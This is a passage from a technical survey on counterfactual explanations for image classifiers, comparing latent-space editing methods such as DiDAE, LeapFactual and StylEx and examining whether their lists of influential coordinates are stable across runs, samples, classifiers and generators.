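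They find the direction d from one photograph:

1. Make many small random changes to its semantic code and generate an image from each result.
2. Record the classifier's score for each image and the perceptual distance from the photograph.
3. Train a small network, the proxy, to predict both numbers from the code.
4. Compute the gradient of the combined loss through the proxy and take the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

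The gradient comes from the proxy, so the classifier supplies only scores. For each of the other images, the program tries evenly spaced values of α and keeps the one with the lowest loss. This is still a search, but along one line instead of through 512 dimensions.

On celebrity portraits, one direction per classifier flipped 96.0% to 97.5% of predictions for smiles and perceived age. On chest X-rays, the flip rate ranged from 74.7% for lung lesions to 91.4% for lung opacity. A new classifier needs a new proxy but not a new generator, so this is one of the easier methods to transfer.

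A shared direction can still suit some images badly. Suppose the logit is z₁ · z₂ and must rise by 2 to flip the class. At the source image (2, 0.1), the gradient is (0.1, 2), so the direction runs almost entirely along z₂, and the flip needs a step of about 0.97. An image at (0.1, 2) needs a step of about 4.6 in the same direction, but only about 0.97 along its own gradient. The shared direction flips both images if α can be large enough, but the second edit is nearly five times as large and mainly changes the less effective coordinate.

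The direction also has no single meaning. One age direction altered a woman's skin and mouth area but only the upper lip in two men. Sobieski and Biecek repeated the procedure from five source photographs and tested each resulting direction on 128 portraits. The flip rates were almost identical (mean 96.4%, standard deviation 0.8 points), but the directions changed the eyes and chin in visibly different ways. A high flip rate is therefore compatible with several accounts of what the classifier uses.

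To get more than one edit per image, they also computed the second derivatives of the proxy's loss and took the perpendicular directions along which the loss curves most. For smiles, the best three directions flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of the predictions. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, one of these directions flipped 99.2%, compared with 78.3% for the gradient direction.

AttFind's results are reusable in the same way. Once probing has found a StyleSpace coordinate that controls glasses, for example, changing that coordinate for a new face takes one pass through the generator. Probing takes far more compute than training a proxy, but it gives a single coordinate, whereas Sobieski and Biecek's method gives a mixture of 512.

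### Latent spaces trained around the classifier

StylEx trains its generator with the classifier and then has to search for the influential coordinates. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, choose before training which coordinates will be influential. They split the latent code into a few coordinates α and the remaining coordinates β, and train the generator to maximise

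I(α; Y) + λ · D

where Y is the classifier's output for the generated image and D rewards images that resemble the training data. I(α; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing α reduces the uncertainty about Y. If the sign of α settles a balanced yes-or-no output, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the output goes against the sign 10% of the time, it is 0.53 bits. The program draws α and β independently at random, so any link between α and Y must come from α's effect on the image.

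For a classifier that separates threes from eights, changing α altered the strokes that distinguish the two digits, while β controlled features such as slant and thickness. The user gets a named coordinate without any search, but each classifier needs its own generator.

The answer is also an average over all generated images, and mutual information can miss a coordinate that affects the output only in combination with another. Suppose the classifier outputs "yes" exactly when α and β have the same sign. Reversing the sign of α then flips the prediction on every image, but knowing α alone doesn't help predict the output, so their mutual information is zero. It would rise to 1 bit only if training placed both features among the α coordinates.

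GdVAE goes further and builds the classifier into the generative model. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues introduced it in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder* (2024). A VAE encodes the image, and the classifier treats the codes of each class as a bell-shaped cloud around a typical code, the class's prototype. If the clouds of two classes have the same shape, the score that separates them is linear, w·z + b. A formula then gives the nearest code with any desired score t:

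z′ = z + (t − w·z − b) · w / ‖w‖²

For w = (3, 4), b = 0 and z = (−1, 0), the score is −3. To reach a score of 2, the formula adds 5 · (3, 4) / 25 = (0.6, 0.8), giving the code (−0.4, 0.8). The calculation is not iterative, so it cannot get stuck, and the vector w shows how much each coordinate counts. This works only because the classifier has such a simple form. Like Clarity, GdVAE explains only the classifier it contains, so it cannot explain an image classifier that has already been trained.

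### Learned paths between classes

Flow matching, which CLEAR uses to guide its edits, can also carry images from one class to another. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to connect a VAE's latent codes with random noise, along a different path for each class the classifier predicts. Following the current class's path backwards removes the information about that class, and following the target class's path forwards then adds the new class's information. Cao and colleagues call these two steps a leap.

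In a simplified version with one coordinate, a code is the sum of a class centre and an offset specific to the face. If the centres are −0.25 for "serious" and 0.25 for "smiling", a serious face with an offset of 0.1 has the code −0.15. A full leap replaces the old centre with the new one and keeps the offset, which gives 0.35. A shorter leap might use a mix of 60% of the old centre and 40% of the new one, which gives 0.05. LeapFactual makes many short leaps because they preserve more of the original image.

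After each leap, the program decodes the image and queries the classifier, because the next leap starts from the image's current class. Cao and colleagues used 10 leaps for faces, 15 for digits and 250 for galaxies, so the galaxies needed five times as many classifier queries as a 50-step gradient search. Because the method needs no backward passes, the classifier can be a system without gradients or even a person. On digits, LeapFactual reached the target class for 98.7% of the images, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search through the same VAE.

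An edited image can reach the target class without being a good example of it. Cao and colleagues edited images to change the predictions of a weak galaxy classifier, trained on a fifth of the data, then tested the edits on a stronger one trained on all of it. The weak classifier assigned 98.2% of the edits to the target class, but the stronger one assigned only 47.4% to it. After 25 further leaps that strengthened the features of the target class, the figures were 96.1% and 81.7%. The extra leaps produce better training images, and adding such images to the training data improved a classifier. These images are less useful for explaining the weak classifier, because they include features that were not needed to change its prediction.

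In CounterFlow, Sevellec and colleagues remove the repeated queries by training one network to transform images from any class to any other, without passing through noise or a latent code. They pair each training image x₀ with an image x₁ from the target class that has a nearby VAE code. The network learns to output the difference x₁ − x₀ at random points on the straight line between the two images, (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁. A penalty applies when the classifier does not assign the image to the target class, and it grows as t approaches 1.

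To explain an image, the program queries the classifier once for the current class, then follows the learned path in 40 steps. On CIFAR-10, this produced the requested class for every image, with about a nine-hundredth of the arithmetic that FastDiME needed. However, following a single path does not always take the least computation. On handwritten digits, LeapFactual took about 0.9 million operations per image and CounterFlow about 175 million, because LeapFactual works on short codes and CounterFlow on pixels. Sevellec and colleagues tested no images larger than 32 × 32 pixels.

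Their ablations raise a doubt about how much these edits reveal about the classifier. Without the classification penalty, the path still led to the requested class for 68.9% of the images. The classifier had sorted the training images into classes, but it was 94.8% accurate, so those classes were close to the true labels. Most of the edit therefore seems to reflect how the classes differ in the data. In most of the example paths that Sevellec and colleagues show, the prediction also changed early, so the later steps altered the image more than the flip required.

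LeapFactual and CounterFlow both need retraining when the classifier changes, because its predictions determine their training data. Both return an edited image but cannot identify which coordinate flipped the prediction, and CounterFlow has no latent coordinates.

### Reading the classifier's last layer

It's also possible to do without a generator. Many classifiers end in a linear layer, in which the logit of class k is

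bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ · hⱼ

and hⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the layer before. Each neuron contributes wₖⱼ · hⱼ, and a program can read off all the contributions after one forward pass. VisionLogic, which Geng and colleagues introduced in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (2025), builds on this layer. It turns neurons into statements that are either true or false, combines them into logical rules for each class, and uses changes to the image to find the visual concept behind each statement.

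The contributions and the constant bₖ add up exactly to the logit, but each contribution depends on which activation level counts as zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3. Adding 1 to its activation on every image and subtracting 1.5 from bₖ leaves the logit unchanged, but raises the contribution to 4.5.

A more practical loss is that users can't raise one of these neurons and see the image redrawn, because the neurons are internal features of the classifier, not latent coordinates of a generator. The method can identify a region that activates a neuron, but it can't show how that region would have to change to alter the prediction. It also requires a classifier with a suitable final layer.

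### Editing along a dictionary of directions

Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE), a method that Bender and colleagues published in October 2026, combine a linear readout with a generator. The encoder is an unchanged foundation model, a large pretrained network such as CLIP that can supply features for many classifiers. A diffusion model learns to generate images from the encoder's codes.

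The method also needs a dictionary, a list of directions v₁, v₂ and so on in the space of codes. With labelled images, a formula finds directions that match attributes such as "blond". Without labels, the dictionary can come from the directions in which the codes vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each code with a few entries from a long list. Every image has a coefficient cₖ for each direction, and an edit replaces it with a new value cₖ′:

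z′ = z + (cₖ′ − cₖ) · vₖ

The new value is the largest or smallest that the coefficient takes in a set of validation images.

Bender and colleagues decide whether to raise or lower the coefficient by fitting a linear approximation of the classifier, w·z + b, to the codes. Suppose this score is 1.2 for an image and w·vₖ is −0.5. Raising the coefficient by 1 then lowers the score by 0.5, so a rise of 2.4 would bring it to zero. If the coefficient is 0.4, raising it to a maximum of 3.0 adds 2.6 and lowers the score to −0.1, which changes the approximation's prediction. If the maximum were 2.0, the score would fall only to 0.4 and the prediction would stay the same.

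The program then has to redraw this particular image with the new code, rather than generate just any image that fits the code. It first finds the noise from which the diffusion model reproduces the original under the old code, then runs the model on the same noise with the new code. The noise preserves much of what the code doesn't specify, such as pose and background texture. The program needs to calculate the noise only once per image and can reuse it for every edit.

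Bender and colleagues tested DiDAE on three classifiers that had learned to rely on a misleading feature. In Square, a set of artificial images of a square on a plain background, background brightness predicted the label in training. In portraits, gender predicted blond hair, and in tissue scans from the Camelyon17 collection, the hospital predicted a tumour. The table gives counterfactuals per second on one A100 GPU. The percentages are the share of images for which the better of two edits flipped the predictions of both the classifier and a separate model trained to imitate it.

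| Method | Square | Blond hair | Tissue scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDAE | 47.8 (81.9%) | 14.3 (58.9%) | 0.35 (58.3%) |
| Diffusion autoencoder, one direction per classifier | 57.1 (0%) | 15.6 (53.6%) | 1.07 (41.8%) |
| FastDiME | 2.4 (6.9%) | 1.5 (8.4%) | 0.43 (34.6%) |
| SCE | 0.02 (92.1%) | 0.02 (96.5%) | 0.02 (43.0%) |

DiME and ACE were as slow as SCE, at 0.02 to 0.03 counterfactuals per second. On Square, DiDAE was about 2,400 times faster than SCE, the smoothed gradient search from the same group, but only 20 times faster than FastDiME. On the tissue scans, FastDiME was slightly faster than DiDAE. SCE flipped more predictions on Square and the portraits, but Bender and colleagues note that it often flipped those on faces with masks and textures that no longer looked like a real face. These patterns can also fool the imitation, so a high percentage does not guarantee a meaningful edit.

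They prefer to test whether the counterfactuals help repair the classifier. A teacher picks out edits that changed only the misleading feature, and the classifier trains on them with their original labels. Gain is the share of the remaining error on balanced real images that this training removes. DiDAE's Gain was 35.5% for blond hair and 35.0% for tissue scans, compared with 23.4% and 22.2% for SCE. On Square, SCE scored higher, with 90.6% against 77.0% for DiDAE. The SCE results for blond hair and tissue come from one run each, and DiDAE's tissue results varied by about 10 points between runs, so only the blond hair result clearly favours DiDAE. Each repair used 1,000 counterfactuals, which would take DiDAE 21 seconds and SCE about 14 hours at the speeds measured on Square.

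### How many flips survive the decoder

DiDAE can also rank the directions in a dictionary by their effect on one classifier. It fits the linear imitation with an L1 penalty, so that most directions drop out, and then tests the rest on each image in three steps. It first checks whether an edit changes the linear imitation's prediction (a latent flip). If so, it decodes the edit and checks whether the real classifier's prediction changes too (an ambient flip). Finally, it encodes the new image and counts the flip as verified if the coefficient moved the intended way. Directions with more verified flips rank higher.

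Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. To create a known shortcut, they trained the classifier only on fireboat photographs in which the dictionary's water-jet direction was active and lifeboat photographs in which it was inactive. The ranking put the water jet first, with 444 latent flips. Of these, 109 also changed the real classifier's prediction (ambient flips), and 92 passed every check (verified flips). A direction with the automatic label "hertfordshire" had the second-highest number of latent flips, 309, but only 4 survived the checks. Without the decoder and the real classifier, it would have looked like one of the most influential directions.

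The test favours the method in one respect, because Bender and colleagues selected the training images with the same direction that the ranking later had to find, so the dictionary was certain to contain it. They also tested a classifier of freight and passenger railway carriages, trained on ordinary photographs with no planted feature. A direction for the body of the carriage ranked first, rail tracks second with 40 verified flips, and graffiti third. Earlier work had reported graffiti as a misleading feature of freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The before-and-after pictures showed that the "tracks" direction actually stood for a view straight down a railway line, and the classifier called even an empty line a freight car.

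Ranking is also a form of probing, in which the linear imitation is used to choose which directions to decode. Probing all 6,144 directions once on 500 images would take about 3 million decoded images, whereas the water jet example needed 444. However, the program never decodes a direction that the linear imitation leaves out, and the later checks do not recover it because they only remove false candidates. In the leaf example, two coordinates mattered mainly through their product, which a linear model cannot represent.

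Verification is also limited because it confirms that a coefficient moved, but other features may have changed with it. Bender and colleagues found that many of the rail-track edits rebuilt the whole scene instead of adding rails. They also found that far fewer latent flips survive on ImageNet photographs than on faces or squares.

### When does training pay off?

Training is worthwhile once the time saved on individual images exceeds the time spent on it. The break-even number of images is

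N = extra training time / (search time per image − amortised time per image)

Suppose training takes 100 GPU-hours, or 360,000 seconds. If a search takes 40 seconds per image and the trained method takes 0.1 seconds, each image saves 39.9 seconds, and the total time saved exceeds the training time after about 9,000 images. The table also applies the 39.9-second saving to the training times that Cao and colleagues report for LeapFactual's flow network on one A100. The last row is calculated for a faster search.

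| Extra training | Saving per image | Images needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GPU-hours | 39.9 s | about 9,000 |
| 22 hours (faces) | 39.9 s | about 2,000 |
| 2 hours (galaxies) | 39.9 s | about 180 |
| 80 seconds (digits) | 39.9 s | about 2 |
| 100 GPU-hours | 0.4 s | about 900,000 |

The saving in the last row is the difference between FastDiME and DiDAE on Square. The same training makes up for the time it takes after 9,000 images if it replaces a slow search, but only after a hundred times as many if it replaces a fast one. On the tissue scans, FastDiME was faster, so the training would never save time.

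The calculation of time saved should include only training that the search does not need. Every method in Bender and colleagues' comparison requires a generative model trained on the same kind of images, and DiDAE's is about the same size as the others. Fitting the dictionary and the linear imitation adds only seconds, so if no generator exists yet, DiDAE saves time over SCE from the first image. Someone who already has a generator that suits SCE but not DiDAE would have to include the time to train a new one.

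Failures raise the break-even number. If the trained method succeeds on 60% of the images and a 40-second search handles the rest, the average time is 0.1 + 0.4 × 40 = 16.1 seconds. The saving drops to 23.9 seconds per image, so it takes about 15,000 images to make up for 100 GPU-hours of training. For a method such as C3LT or CounterFlow, which needs retraining for each classifier, that threshold applies to each classifier separately. A laboratory that updates its classifier each month and explains a few hundred images in between would use less GPU time with a search.

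## Do repeated searches return the same coordinates?

When a laboratory repeats the search on each new version of its classifier, the list of influential coordinates may change between versions. The change is informative only if two searches on the same version would have agreed. Agreement depends on what differs between the searches: the starting point, the sample of images, the image itself, the classifier or the generator. Researchers have run tests related to each of these, but hardly any compare lists of coordinates. The right-hand column of the table lists comparisons that seem not to have been published.

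| What changes | What researchers have tested | What seems untested |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | whether the edited images stay similar | whether the coordinate lists agree |
| Sample of images | shared directions from different source photographs | whether AttFind returns the same list |
| The image, slightly | counterfactuals for tables of data | latent coordinates of an image |
| Classifier, retrained | whether old counterfactuals still work | whether a new search finds the same features |
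| Generator, retrained | matching features between generators | whether searches in both find the same features |

Repeating a search exactly tests very little. AttFind has no random starting point, so a second run on the same images returns the same list, apart from any effect of the random detail that StyleGAN2 adds. A gradient search that always starts from the encoder's code is just as predictable.

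### A match with the original weights

In their 2022 replication of StylEx, van de Geijn and colleagues recovered the attributes that Lang's team had reported for the perceived-age classifier. They rebuilt the system in a different software framework and copied in the weights of the one trained model that Lang's team had released. They then ran AttFind on 250 latent codes from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. The top four attributes, led by skin pigmentation, ranked in the same order as in the original.

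This result is a check on the code. The two frameworks pad images differently in some layers and have different default settings, and van de Geijn and colleagues had to correct for both. Small differences in the classifier's probabilities remained, but they did not change the top four. For one portrait, *Explaining in Style* gives a probability of 17%, whereas the rebuilt classifier and the released notebook both give 39%, so that discrepancy must have arisen before the rebuilding.

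The match is no evidence that a newly trained generator would lead to the same attributes, because the generator, encoder and classifier all kept their original weights. Van de Geijn and colleagues also trained their own models, but training was volatile, and they ran out of time before they could run AttFind on the one that converged. They suspected that replicating StylEx successfully might depend on chance. Van der Vleuten and colleagues, in the other 2022 replication, trained new models at reduced resolution, so comparing their coordinates with the original ones would not separate the effects of retraining and resolution.

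Volatile training makes the results less stable as well as requiring more compute. When researchers keep only a successful run, their choice of generator depends partly on luck. Two successful runs could also divide the visible features among their channels differently.

### Fifteen starting points for one image

In January 2026, Zaher and colleagues published the most careful test of how the starting point affects the search. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, searches for a path of codes instead of a single code. To turn a cat into a dog, it first draws a line in latent space from the cat's code to the code of a real dog, so the choice of dog sets the starting point. It then adjusts the points in between so that each image differs as little as possible from the next, as measured by a network trained to resist adversarial examples. After 200 steps, it also lets the end of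 the path move, and for another 300 steps it pulls that end towards the cat while a classifier penalty keeps it in the class "dog".

Zaher and colleagues ran the method 15 times per image, each time with a different example of the target class. They compared the 15 results with LPIPS, the perceptual distance that StylEx also uses in training, and calculated three measures of spread:

- The dispersion ratio is the average distance between the 15 counterfactuals, divided by the average distance between random images of the target class.
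- The contraction ratio divides the same average by the distance between the 15 examples that started the runs.
- The diameter is the distance between the two counterfactuals that differ most.

| Edit | Dispersion ratio | Contraction ratio | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat to dog | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Not smiling to smiling | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Bald to hairy | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

For the cats, the 15 counterfactuals differed from each other about a fifth as much as two random dogs do. Some of this agreement is built in, because every run has to stay close to the same photograph. It is fairer to compare the differences between runs with the size of the edit. On the animal pictures, the LPIPS distance between an original and its counterfactual averaged 0.24. If LPIPS behaved like Euclidean distance, unrelated edits of that size would be about 0.34 apart (0.24 × √2). Even the most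 different pair was only 0.17 apart on average, so the runs seem to make much the same edit. This comparison is rough because the 0.24 also covers other animal edits. Zaher and colleagues report these measures only for their own method.

However, the experiment compares images, and similar images can come from different coordinates. Suppose two coordinates both open the mouth. If one run changes the first and another changes the second, the runs produce the same image but have no changed coordinates in common. Stable images are still useful to someone who only looks at the pictures, but checking whether the searches return the same coordinates would also require comparing the 15 change vectors.

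### A new sample of images

The choice of source image affects a direction shared by a whole dataset. Sobieski and Biecek tried five source photographs and got almost the same flip rate from each, but visibly different edits. AttFind averages over many images, which should make its results more consistent, but van de Geijn and colleagues report a single list of coordinates from 250 codes, without a second sample or error bars.

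The missing test would take almost no extra computation. A program that has stored the drop in the logit for every coordinate and image can split the images into two random halves and select a list of coordinates from each half, without generating new images. Repeating the split a few hundred times shows how often each coordinate is selected.

Agreement between two lists is meaningful only in comparison with chance. If each list contains k items out of K possible ones, two random lists share k²/K items on average. For two top-10 lists from 9,088 style values, that is 100/9,088, or 0.011 items. Sharing even two coordinates would happen by chance about once in 20,000 pairs of lists. A corrected score for lists that share r items is

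(r − k²/K) / (k − k²/K)

which is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical lists. The table gives the score for two top-10 lists that share five items.

| Items on the list | Number of possible items | Shared by chance | Corrected score for five shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style values | 9,088 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Coordinates of W | 512 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| CelebA attribute names | 40 | 2.5 | 0.33 |

Comparing names instead of coordinates makes agreement look better than it is. Random lists are also an easy baseline to beat, because some coordinates change the whole picture so much that they may rank highly for almost any classifier. The overlap between the lists for two unrelated classifiers, such as one for age and one for lipstick, would be a stricter baseline.

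### Why the top of the list looks too strong

AttFind chooses the largest average out of thousands, and chance usually accounts for part of it. Suppose that each of the 9,088 coordinates raised the logit on some images and lowered it on others, with no effect on average. Averages over 250 images would still differ from zero, typically by about one standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual drops divided by √250. If the averages were independent and normally distributed, the largest would be about 3.8 standard errors above zero, or about 4.0 if the search tried both directions.

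With a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.032, so the winning coordinate would seem to lower the logit by about 0.13. A coordinate chosen in advance would reach 3.8 standard errors only about once in 14,000 samples. The winning coordinate would therefore pass an ordinary significance test even though it has no effect.

In practice, the averages for channels that do similar things are correlated, which tends to lower the maximum, while a few images with extreme drops can raise it. The figure will vary, but the problem remains whenever a search uses the same images to choose a coordinate and to estimate its effect.

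Selecting only the top coordinates can also make a list unstable, even when every listed effect is real. Suppose 100 coordinates each lower the logit by exactly 0.20 on average, the others do nothing, and the standard error is 0.03. The coordinate with the largest measured effect will appear to lower the logit by about 0.28. If a program ranks coordinates by average effect, sampling error alone determines which of the 100 reach the top ten, so two samples would share only one of their top ten on average (10 × 10 / 100). Low overlap can therefore mean that many coordinates matter about equally, which a ranked list of ten cannot show.

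The remedy is to choose the coordinates on one set of images and estimate their effects on another. This adds little computation, because the second set needs edits only for the chosen coordinates. Testing ten coordinates in known directions on 250 new images takes 2,750 passes, including those for the unedited images, compared with about 4.5 million for the original search. Testing fewer candidates also makes a real effect easier to confirm. Keeping the risk of any false alarm at 5% requires an average effect of more than about 4.5 standard errors with 18,176 candidates, but only about 2.6 with ten.

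### Nearly identical images, different explanations

A small crop or a little noise changes an image's code only slightly, but it can lead a search to return a very different explanation. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, measure this instability as the expected distance between the counterfactuals of an input and a slightly altered copy. They warn that with an L1 penalty, two neighbouring inputs may get explanations based on entirely different features.

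An L1 search is likely to return different coordinates for similar images when two coordinates affect the logit almost equally. If the logit has slopes of 3 and 2.9 along two coordinates at one image, and 2.9 and 3 at its neighbour, the search moves only the first coordinate for one image and only the second for the other. An L2 search would move both coordinates for both images, so part of the instability comes from the L1 penalty.

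For coordinate lists, it makes more sense to compare the change vectors than the edited codes. Artelt and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with d input features, adding random noise with variance 1 to every feature gives an expected squared distance of d − 1 between the counterfactuals for the original and noisy inputs. But the closest counterfactual lies straight across the boundary, so the change has the same direction for every input. The counterfactuals move apart only because the inputs did, and the features that explain the prediction stay the same.

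### Is instability a fault of the search?

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, discuss a measure that compares an input x with its neighbours xⱼ in the data. If E(x) is the explanation of x, the measure is the largest value of

‖E(x) − E(xⱼ)‖ / ‖x − xⱼ‖

A high value means that a small change in the input produced a large change in the explanation. Laugel and colleagues argue that the classifier's boundary can cause this, rather than the search. Two neighbouring inputs may lie near different parts of the boundary, or the boundary may be irregular between them, and an accurate local explanation then has to change. They also point out that a method that gave every input the same explanation would be perfectly stable, even if the explanation were wrong.

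*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) supports this argument with an example. Suppose one class fills a disc of radius 1 and the other class surrounds it. The inputs (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are 0.02 apart, but their closest counterfactuals, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), are 2 apart. The ratio of the second distance to the first grows without limit as the inputs move closer to the centre. Even a search that always finds the closest counterfactual is unstable here, because the closest point switches sides when the input crosses the centre.

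Leofante and Potyka conclude that the method should return several counterfactuals, because users in nearly identical situations expect similar explanations and a single answer doesn't show that others were almost as good. They consider a method that returns every counterfactual whose distance from the input is within ε of the smallest possible. They prove that the closest counterfactual for one input is then also returned for any input of the same class less than ε/2 away. In the disc example with ε = 0.05, both inputs would get points all the way around the circle, so their answers would agree, but there would be infinitely many points to report.

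Their practical version returns at most five counterfactuals. It takes training examples from the other class, starting with the closest, and keeps those that lie in sufficiently different directions from the input. For each one, it then finds the point where the class changes on the line back to the input. They compared this method with DiCE, which also returns several counterfactuals, by adding noise to inputs and measuring how far each method's answers moved. Their method was steadier, with an average distance of 0.21 against 0.33 for DiCE on diabetes data, and 0.88 against 1.73 on online news data. These tests used tabular data, not images. Because both methods return sets, the comparison does not measure the benefit of a set over a single answer.

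The two positions are largely compatible. Laugel and colleagues explain why the closest counterfactual can jump, and Leofante and Potyka change the output so that the jump matters less. They differ on what users should expect. A jump between near-equal alternatives is a defect if the aim is to treat similar people alike, even when the search is exact. But if the aim is to describe the classifier, it would be a mistake to hide a real irregularity in its boundary. Latent coordinates are meant to describe the classifier, and several short lists of them per image would do that better than one.

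Several lists still would not reveal whether a search had simply got stuck. A cheap check is to swap the edits. Suppose two nearly identical portraits get different explanations, one based on glasses and the other on hair. Apply the hair edit to the first portrait:

- If it flips the prediction with a change of about the same size as the glasses edit, both routes exist and the search happened to choose one.
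- If it does so with a much smaller change, the search on the first portrait missed a better solution.
- If the prediction stays the same, the classifier responds differently to the two portraits, and the difference between the explanations is real.

Each swap takes one pass through the generator and the classifier.

### A retrained classifier

Most research on retraining is about whether an old counterfactual still works. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 methods for making counterfactuals more robust, of which 18 deal with changes to the model and only five with changes to the input. The usual measure for the first group is validity after retraining, the share of counterfactuals that still get the desired class from the updated classifier. This is the right measure for someone who has made the changes in a counterfactual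 from a bank's model and applies for the loan again.

Validity can stay high even when a retrained classifier uses different features. Suppose an age classifier responds to grey hair and glasses, and an edit adds both. If the retrained classifier responds only to glasses, the old edit still works, but a new search should no longer list hair. Conversely, an edit that barely crossed the old boundary may fail on the new classifier even though both use the same features.

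A search that returned the same coordinates for both classifiers in the first case would be wrong. Jiang and colleagues note that models trained for the same task with similar accuracy can still behave differently for the same individual, so we should expect some disagreement between their explanations. The test needs a measure of how much the classifiers themselves differ. With an ordinary generator, a program can easily obtain this by generating the edited images once, showing them to both classifiers and comparing the two tables of drops. Because the images are identical, any difference in the tables comes from the classifiers.

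With StylEx, a new classifier also needs a new generator, so a change in the list could come from either.

### Why coordinate numbers do not carry over to a new generator

In the face generator that Wu and colleagues studied, channel 501 of layer 6 controls smiling. If this channel and channel 502 were swapped, along with all the weights attached to each, the generator would produce exactly the same images, but channel 502 would control the smile. Training starts from random weights, so every channel order is equally likely. Two generators could therefore learn identical features and still give top-10 lists with no channel numbers in common.

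The sign of a style value is arbitrary, like its units. Reversing the signs of both a style value and the weights it multiplies leaves every image unchanged, but increasing the value then removes the smile instead of adding it.

Other latent spaces allow even more freedom. StyleGAN2 draws its 512 starting numbers from a distribution that is the same in every direction, so rotating the space Z and adjusting the next layer to match doesn't change the images. Each coordinate of the rotated space is a mixture of all the old ones. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces* (Kalinin, 2026) describes a similar freedom in VAEs. The encoder and decoder can absorb any invertible linear change to the codes without affecting the reconstruction, and only the regularisation term limits the choice. Kalinin also warns that the axes need not correspond to separate physical factors, even when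 groups of data line up with them.

### When does training recover the same factors?

Identifiability theory studies when a trained network must recover the factors that produced its data, whatever its random starting weights. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that every optimal network trained as a classifier stores the relevant factors up to a linear mixture if its internal code has at least as many dimensions as there are such factors. They also prove that with fewer dimensions, the optimal code is in general a nonlinear distortion of the factors.

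Two networks can hold the same information in different coordinates if one code is a linear mixture of the other. Suppose *a* measures a face's smile and *b* its hair colour. One network might store *a* and *b* separately, and another might store *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. A smile classifier whose logit is *a* would depend on only one coordinate of the first code. In the second code, it would depend equally on both, and changing either one alone would also change the hair colour.

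Zhou and Klindt need further conditions to recover individual factors. One set requires non-negative factors with a particular distribution, non-negative activations, exactly as many dimensions as factors, and a preference for small activations. Under these conditions, each coordinate of the optimal code stores one factor. They trained networks on artificial data from ten random starts. All versions recovered the factors up to a linear mixture, but only the version with sparse data and non-negative outputs matched them one to one.

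When only a few factors are active at a time, a separate step called sparse dictionary learning can recover them from the mixture.

These theorems do not cover StyleGAN2, which learns to generate images, not classify them. Its nonlinear function after each layer acts on every channel separately, so blending StyleSpace channels usually changes the images, whereas reordering them does not. This may help explain why StyleSpace channels are less entangled than the coordinates of Z, but it does not guarantee that two trained generators will divide the features the same way. Even in Zhou and Klindt's most favourable case, the order and scale of the coordinates remain arbitrary, so stability across generators can only mean that searches find the same visible features.

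### Matching features between generators

Matching has to rely on what a coordinate does to the image. Olson, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-GAN Auditing*, introduced a method, xGA, that finds corresponding directions in two independently trained generators. It describes each direction δ by the average kind of change it causes in an outside feature space:

h = F(G(z + αδ)) − F(G(z))

F is a pretrained image network separate from both generators, and α is the step size. If a direction in each generator adds glasses, their vectors h should point the same way. The program trains 12 pairs of directions so that vectors are similar within a pair and dissimilar between pairs. It also searches for features that only one of the generators can produce.

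Olson and colleagues tested xGA on seven generators, each trained on CelebA portraits without certain features, such as hats or glasses, and compared each one with a generator trained on the full collection. To score a pair of directions, they used an attribute classifier to measure how much each direction changed every attribute, ignoring the sign, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists of changes. xGA scored 0.660. Five methods that found directions in each generator separately and then matched them scored between 0.382 and 0.567, even though the matching used the same attribute classifier as the scoring.

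These scores are less impressive than they look, because the cosine similarity of two lists without negative numbers can't be negative. If one direction changes "glasses" by 0.4 and "beard" by 0.1, and another changes them by 0.1 and 0.4, the score is 0.47 even though each direction mainly changes a different feature. The score also ignores sign, so it treats adding glasses the same as removing them. The lead of 0.093 over the best alternative is uncertain too, since it is only about 1.5 standard errors given the spread over seven generators, if the results are independent.

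xGA also trains its directions to agree, so it can find a common feature that neither generator's own search would have ranked highly. A test of stability should run the two searches separately and match the results afterwards. A program could edit the same photographs with every listed coordinate in both generators, record the average vector h for each, and pair up the most similar ones. It should keep the sign, and repeat the matching with randomly chosen coordinates that visibly change the image to establish the chance level.

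The generators in such a test need to be trained from separate random initialisations. Olson and colleagues note that when one generator is a fine-tuned copy of another, their latent directions tend to stay aligned, even if the copy produces cartoons instead of photographs. Searches on two such generators would probably agree far more often than searches on two trained independently, even when coordinates are matched by number.

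## Do people recognise what a coordinate changes?

Pairing coordinates by their visible effect helps a reader only if the reader can see that effect. Lang and colleagues tested this in two user studies for *Explaining in Style*. In one, participants matched animations that showed the same change, and in the other, they described a change in their own words. Other researchers later studied harder questions, such as whether an explanation helps people find a classifier's bias or predict its outputs.

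### Matching animations

A participant in the matching study saw four animations, each showing a picture changing as the program moved one coordinate. The two on the left used the same coordinate. Of the two on the right, one used that coordinate and the other used a different one. The participant had to pick the animation on the right that matched the pair on the left. For example, if the cats on the left opened their mouths, the correct answer was the animation with an opening mouth, and the wrong one might show ears folding down.

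Lang and colleagues ran the test with the top six StylEx coordinates for each classifier and with the top six from the value-based ranking of Wu and colleagues, which used an ordinary generator. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.783 | 0.960 |
| Perceived age | 0.850 | 0.983 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 0.910 | 0.916 |
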